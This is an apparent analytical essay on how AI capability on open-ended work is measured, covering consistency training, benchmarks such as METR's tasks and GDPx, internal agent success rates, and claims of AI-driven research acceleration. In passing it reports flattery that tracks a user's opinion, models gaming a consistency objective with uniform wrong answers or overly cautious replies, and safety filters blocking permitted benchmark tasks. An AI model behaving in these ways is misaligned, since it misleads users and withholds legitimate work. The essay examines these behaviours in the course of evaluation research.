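maximise L + λ × (average of φ)

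Here L is the usual training objective, φ is 0 when a set of answers is consistent and −1 when it isn't, and λ sets how heavily consistency is weighted. To reduce flattery, a trainer could ask the same question twice, with a different user opinion each time, and penalise the model if its answer changes to match the opinion. To keep the model's knowledge coherent, the trainer could teach it a new fact and penalise it for still accepting statements that contradict that fact.

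Judging whether two answers agree is often easier than knowing which is right, so much of this training needs no answer key. But a model can satisfy the objective by giving the same wrong answer to every version of a question. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that it could also do so with overly cautious replies that never contradict each other, and that enforcing consistency may reduce performance where flexibility is useful. They therefore want to combine consistency training with training for helpfulness and specificity. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made flattery worse in models built for the purpose. Their case draws on earlier work with particular kinds of consistency, and it is still unclear whether a general version would carry over to new kinds.

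Training for consistency could also weaken the other methods. LEAD, for example, treats disagreement between votes as a sign that a step is hard. If a model were trained to give consistent answers, its votes would disagree less often, and if its errors remained, the votes would agree on the wrong answer.

### Whether the score belongs to the model

GPT-4.1-mini can't solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi by itself, but a system in which it made every move solved the puzzle without an error. One view is that the achievement belongs to the system. People wrote the strategy, set the length limit and chose the size of the lead, so the run shows only that the model usually gets a single move right. On this view, a test of reasoning should exclude such help, as Apple's researchers excluded code. A score obtained with help is also of little use for predicting how the same model would do in another harness,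 and the two ARC-AGI-3 results for GPT-6 Astra differ enough to make that a practical concern.

The opposite view is that measuring a model without aids is artificial. People do long calculations on paper and have colleagues check them, and they still get credit for the mathematics. Customers also buy whole systems rather than bare models. Meyerson and colleagues go further and present massive decomposition as an alternative to building ever more capable models.

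Both views treat all aids alike, although some supply much more of the solution than others. A voting rule contains no information about the Tower of Hanoi and can only select among the model's own answers. The strategy in the prompt contains most of what there is to know about the puzzle. A proof checker is in between, since it can reject bad steps but can't suggest good ones. It seems reasonable to credit the model with what it achieves with aids like voting, provided researchers also report the computation used, and to credit the whole system with the rest.

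Evaluators can measure how much each aid contributes by removing one at a time, as Pushkin and Abbé did. Without lookahead, o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers fell from 76% to 28%, and without the step that combines sequences from different starting positions, it fell to zero. The ALFWorld results suggest that training can also move an ability from the harness into the model.

### Telling a better step from a worse one

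Each of these methods needs some signal that favours a better step over a worse one. Voting relies on the right answer coming up more often than any single wrong one. FLARE relies on a model's comparison of simulated routes, and a proof checker applies the rules of logic. Consistency training needs an outside standard as well, because without one it may produce answers that agree with each other but are wrong.

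Such a signal is hard to find for the choices that shape a project. Meyerson and colleagues expect that extending their method from execution to ideas will involve uncertainty that more votes can't remove, and proposals that don't match exactly even when they are equally good. Ten attempts at dividing up a proof might produce ten different plans, several of them sound, and counting matching answers would give each plan one vote.

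## Open-ended work without a checkable answer

Reinforcement learning, like voting, needs a way to judge which attempts at a task were better. A program can do this for sums and code. For a research plan or advice to a client, a developer has to ask people for their opinions or wait to see how things turn out.

### Slow rewards and graders who disagree

Waiting to see how open-ended work turns out is a poor way to train a model. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is slow to confirm. If a laboratory needs six months to find out whether a direction was fruitful, the result also reflects hundreds of later decisions and some luck, so it is weak evidence about the original choice. Experts can give an opinion sooner, but at an hour per proposal, judging 10,000 attempts would take one reviewer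 about five working years, while a computer can test 10,000 short programs in an afternoon.

Experts also disagree. According to the business site Under30CEO, the research firm SemiAnalysis criticises older benchmarks partly because human experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time on one set of answers. Suppose each answer has a true verdict, good or bad, and each grader independently finds it with probability q. Two graders then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

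agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement of 71% gives a q of about 0.82, so each grader would be wrong on nearly one answer in five. Suppose a useful habit, such as checking every figure against its source, raises a model's true success rate from 50% to 60%. These graders would record a rise from 50% to only about 56.5%. Showing that the habit helps would take roughly 2.4 times as many graded attempts as with a perfect check.

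The extra grading is affordable. Preferences that graders share are a bigger problem, because more grading doesn't average them out. If most graders favour a confident tone, training on their grades will make the model sound more confident whether or not its advice improves.

Some kinds of work may have no correct verdict. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz collects early reactions to Google's Gemini Neon. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks calls it great at writing. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who tests models on detective fiction, praises Gemini's analysis of experiments but considers OpenAI's Astra the clear winner at writing. She also finds that models write better when she asks them to predict the next scene of an existing novel than when she asks them to write one. Even a scene that everyone agreed was bad might therefore be bad because of the prompt rather than the model's ability.

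Benchmark builders usually avoid these difficulties by leaving such work out. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways its original tasks differed from real ones. Automatic scoring restricted the form of the answers, which made the tasks less open-ended and reduced the need for value judgments. Few of the tasks involved mistakes with serious consequences or required careful use of a scarce resource. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether models might soon replace many knowledge workers. This goes too far, since a good deal of paid work is well-specified programming. But the benchmark can't measure how well a model makes value judgments if its tasks don't need them.

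### METR's tests of judgment

In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR included tasks that a program can't mark. In one, a model designs a new AI evaluation, and METR's researchers score the design. The task is reasonably representative of AI research, because a good evaluation has to avoid faults that have spoiled many others, such as tests that reject correct answers. Some of these faults appear only after several models have taken the test, so the researchers have to predict how a design would work in practice.

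METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The same article reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, while models of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". These findings are hard to reconcile. A design might meet the bar without being useful, or the rating might describe a model's designs as a group, while the other finding is about whether any single design was useful.

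A result of zero is worse if people often succeed at the same task. If METR's reviewers found only one human proposal in ten useful, a set of 20 human proposals would contain no useful ones about 12% of the time. The reviewers also know what METR needs, and an outside expert without that knowledge might do badly too.

On the second task, scoring philosophical arguments, models did worse than people. Judging an argument is a different skill from producing one, and it affects training directly because a developer who can't afford 10,000 hours of expert review can have a language model grade the attempts instead. If the grader is a worse judge of arguments than a person, training will pass its mistakes on to the model being trained. Philosophy is an extreme case, though, because able philosophers also disagree about which arguments are good, so a model could lose marks for having different standards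 from the people who set the reference scores.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied agent reliability, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the METR report, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Two ratings a year apart, on a scale that experts apply by judgment, can show that models improved but not how fast.

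### Office projects with thousands of files

Tests of office work have produced some of the lowest scores of 2026, but poor judgment is only one possible cause. AA-Briefcase, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has 91 tasks based on projects that last several weeks. Models must work from thousands of files, including emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and large data exports. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 did best but met every marking criterion on only 3% of the tasks.

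Strict marking could produce that figure almost on its own. By the compounding formula, a model with an independent 84% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria would meet them all about 3% of the time. A manager might be happy with a report that gets 17 of 20 points right, or might find that one of the three missing points makes the rest worthless. Both reports fail under all-or-nothing scoring.

Strictness doesn't fully explain the low scores, because on 31 of the 91 tasks no model scored even 50%. The Decoder also reports that weaker models miss relevant files or hand in something unusable, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that emerge only from combining several sources. For example, an email might move a deadline that a contract in another folder still gives as March. Someone with both documents side by side could easily tell which date applied, so missing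 it is mostly a failure of search and attention.

SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a similar test, on 2 November 2026. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology, law and finance, and sets a default limit of eight hours per task. A model's score is its pass@1 over three attempts at each task, with every field weighted equally. Under30CEO reports that the best overall score was 12% and that nearly every model scored 0% in both finance and law.

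The zeros in those two fields pull the average down only slightly. A model that scored zero in finance and law and 12% overall would average 14.7% in the other nine fields, so it would still fail about six in seven attempts there. Some of these failures have nothing to do with ability. SemiAnalysis notes that safety filters lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

In one finance task, the model works on a private equity deal in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The facts are spread over about 2,000 files. The model could misread $880 million as the price of the whole company, which would put the fund's stake at about $546 million and make every later calculation of the fund's return wrong. It could also make an error of judgment, such as accepting the seller's sales forecast, and a final mark of 0 wouldn't show which kind of mistake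 it had made.

An evaluator could investigate why models fail by rerunning each task with the relevant pages already picked out. If scores rose sharply, the models' main problem would be finding and combining information. If scores stayed low, poor judgment or poor execution would be more likely. OpenAI's older GDPval benchmark supplies every necessary detail in the prompt, which is useful here, although SemiAnalysis complains that it makes the benchmark less like a real job. But GDPval and GDPx use different tasks and marking, so comparing their scores wouldn't show which explanation is right. For now, AA-Briefcase and GDPx are good evidence that models can't yet be trusted to handle a large, messy project unsupervised, but much weaker evidence that they judge badly once they have the facts.

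### A research problem with a measurable goal

Some research, by contrast, leaves the choice of method open but has a result that anyone can measure. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware, and they may change the training method however they like. Since May 2024, they have made 82 documented improvements, which cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

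The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the competition to compare what people and agents achieve for the same money. Interviews with two leading contributors and a model's estimates of the effort behind each improvement both suggested that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs, and had them start from a record set in March 2026. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve equal gains. On smaller budgets, the agent would achieve more.

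The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. By METR's estimate, it would have cost about $2,500 and $3,750 for people to achieve the same gains.

The agents seem to have done only modestly well because they were short of good ideas. The lack of an answer key can't explain their results, because they could time every change they made. The competition's maintainer judged that about 70% of their proposals could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original. He did praise one low-level optimisation from GPT-5.5. The human contributors found the work hard too, and said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

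The agents also joined late, and by March the volunteers had presumably used up many of the easier improvements. The 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, an average gain of about 4% each. The human cost per 1% may also have risen, in which case METR's comparison makes the agents look worse than it should. Stronger models have since overtaken all six.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

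Companies that build AI models can also record how their own staff use them. The staff's tasks are messier than a benchmark's, and nobody designed them to be easy to mark. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of those of four to eight hours, up from 13%.

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that this kind of data proves benchmark-based forecasts are badly wrong. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and tool failures. The corresponding estimates based on METR's benchmark are roughly six hours and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

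OpenAI's four success rates allow a rough check. The table below applies METR's logistic curve for time horizons to these rates, using the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
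| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's benchmark trend. The 80% horizon hardly moved and would take about a year and a half to double at that pace. So progress inside OpenAI looks fast or slow depending largely on the success rate one cares about. Naam chose 80%, which is reasonable for anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

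But the 80% horizon is also less reliable, because it comes from extending a curve fitted to tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would have changed by only about six minutes. The close match with Naam's adjusted figure is therefore partly luck, and showing that the 80% horizon has almost stopped growing would require good data on short tasks.

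The 33-fold gap is inflated partly because METR's times come from people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's estimates concern its own research work. Correcting for the full tenfold advantage that specialists may have would leave gaps of 3.3-fold at OpenAI and 4.1-fold at Google. The benchmark side of the comparison is also extrapolated from a rule that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than measured by running the models on METR's tasks.

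In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that, like most benchmark developers, it mainly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. Models will improve faster on these tasks than on work in general, because the set leaves out tasks on which they are stuck. METR also cites an OpenAI finding that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. Price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, so outside METR's tests, human working time may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for models.

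Some of the remaining gap probably does come from vague goals and missing context. But OpenAI's results by type of work don't follow a simple division between checkable and uncheckable tasks:

| Work at OpenAI | Agent success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Code for running and serving models | 25% |

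The second, third and fourth figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and cover broad categories, while the others cover particular tasks. Agents did far better at communication, which has no answer key, than at writing code that a computer can run and test. Serving code may involve longer tasks and a larger existing system. People may also accept a passable summary more readily than a program that nearly works, so the high figure for communication may partly reflect lenient marking.

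An agent that fails more than half the time can still save work if its failures are cheap to spot. Suppose a task would take a researcher t hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and briefing the agent and checking its result takes c hours. If the researcher catches every failure and then does the job from scratch, the average saving is

p × t − c

For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, the agent saves time if the checking time c is below about 1 hour 23 minutes. Running a test suite takes much less time than that. Checking a plan for an experiment might take longer, because the researcher has to think through the alternatives that the agent rejected. An agent could therefore succeed equally often at both but save time only on the code. TechRadar reports that agents at OpenAI remain weak at research judgment and at planning experiments, and that work which looks finished can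 contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

OpenAI's researchers clearly value the agents. In a survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. Median use reached $2,400 a day in October at list prices. We would expect these results if the agents were valuable under close supervision, and they give little evidence of how the agents would do without it.

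### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

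Many readers saw this as a sign that AI might soon improve itself without people. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But METR measured how fast models improve while people direct the work, whereas Naam estimated the length of task that models can usually finish alone. METR was told that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting staff, although METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. A company can therefore double its pace with agents that fail many long tasks, provided its researchers catch the failures.

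AI's role in the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from the use of AI. Combined with the factor of 1.9, this would mean that without AI help, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain a large part of the change, though they don't settle how much AI contributed.

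Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, and it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate of 1.9 also depends on unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

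Staff reports point in the same direction but are hard to use. In informal polls and interviews, people with access to Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company if it applies to only part of the work. If AI makes a share s of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

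overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/12)

and an s of about 55% gives a factor of two. The other 45%, which might include waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next, would then take up about nine-tenths of the time.

The calculation assumes that the twelvefold figure is accurate, which METR has given good reasons to doubt. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to the sample size and question framing of the company's staff survey. It added that its own research had shown how difficult it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. People who use an agent all day notice when it finishes an afternoon's work in minutes, but may not count the hours they spent on results they later threw away.

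METR's findings apply to "well-specified tasks", which is their most important limit for open-ended work. If a capability index starts to grow twice as fast, that shows faster progress only on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. In Epoch AI's study of whether progress had sped up, the three measures that accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify the answers and developers have focused their training. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify.

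OpenAI's internal index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch's index since late 2024. That is a difference of about a sixth, so OpenAI's figures don't show a doubling even on benchmarks. The difference may not be real, because the two indices use different tests.

### Open problems in mathematics

The best evidence that models can do open-ended research comes from mathematics. Mowshowitz reported in November that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which has major consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. He also reported that Anthropic had proved that VP is not equal to VNP. Roughly, this means that some polynomials with a short description can't be calculated by any reasonably short sequence of additions and multiplications.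 The result is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem but doesn't settle it.

If these proofs hold, no training set contained the answers and no benchmark supplied a method. Finding such a proof involves many decisions that nobody can grade at the time, such as which theory to build on and when to abandon an approach. A solver that was good only at carrying out other people's plans would be unlikely to find one.

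How far to trust the results depends on who has checked them and what they checked. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is written in Lean, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A computer can verify every step of a Lean proof, so nobody has to read either version to know whether the steps follow from one another. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is really the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, but both jobs are small compared with refereeing the argument. A claim this important needs more than an enthusiastic newsletter to support it. Mathematicians outside Anthropic need to run the checker themselves and confirm the result.

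The checker may also help to explain the success, because poor judgment about each attempt matters much less when a reliable check comes at the end. Suppose a model proves a difficult lemma in only 1% of its attempts. With 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%, and the checker will identify any that do. The same model could write 500 designs for an AI evaluation, and one of them might be excellent, but METR's staff would have to read all 500 to find it, and a weaker judge might reject it.

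The proofs might come from good mathematical taste, from an enormous search with ordinary taste, or from Alpoge, since joint credit doesn't show who chose the approach. An account of the abandoned attempts would help, because an agent that found the right route on its third try has shown more judgment than one that tried ten thousand. In the earlier formalisation of a proof about the Vlasov equation, the agent proved lemmas well but couldn't reliably judge how to divide the work, so an agent can be good at proving things without having good judgment about how to approach them.

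Announced successes also don't give a success rate. Rodriguez illustrates the pace of progress with a problem that had been open for 87 years before AI helped to settle it, but companies have little reason to publicise the problems on which their models made no progress. Choosing a list of open problems in advance and reporting every attempt would give a much better measure.

People had also chosen the problems long before the models existed. Mathematicians have agreed for more than a century that the Riemann hypothesis is worth proving, and the goal can be stated exactly. A researcher in a newer field often has to find a question that is both important and within reach, and may learn only years later whether it was. METR's evaluation-design task comes closer to testing the ability to find such questions than any proof of a famous conjecture.
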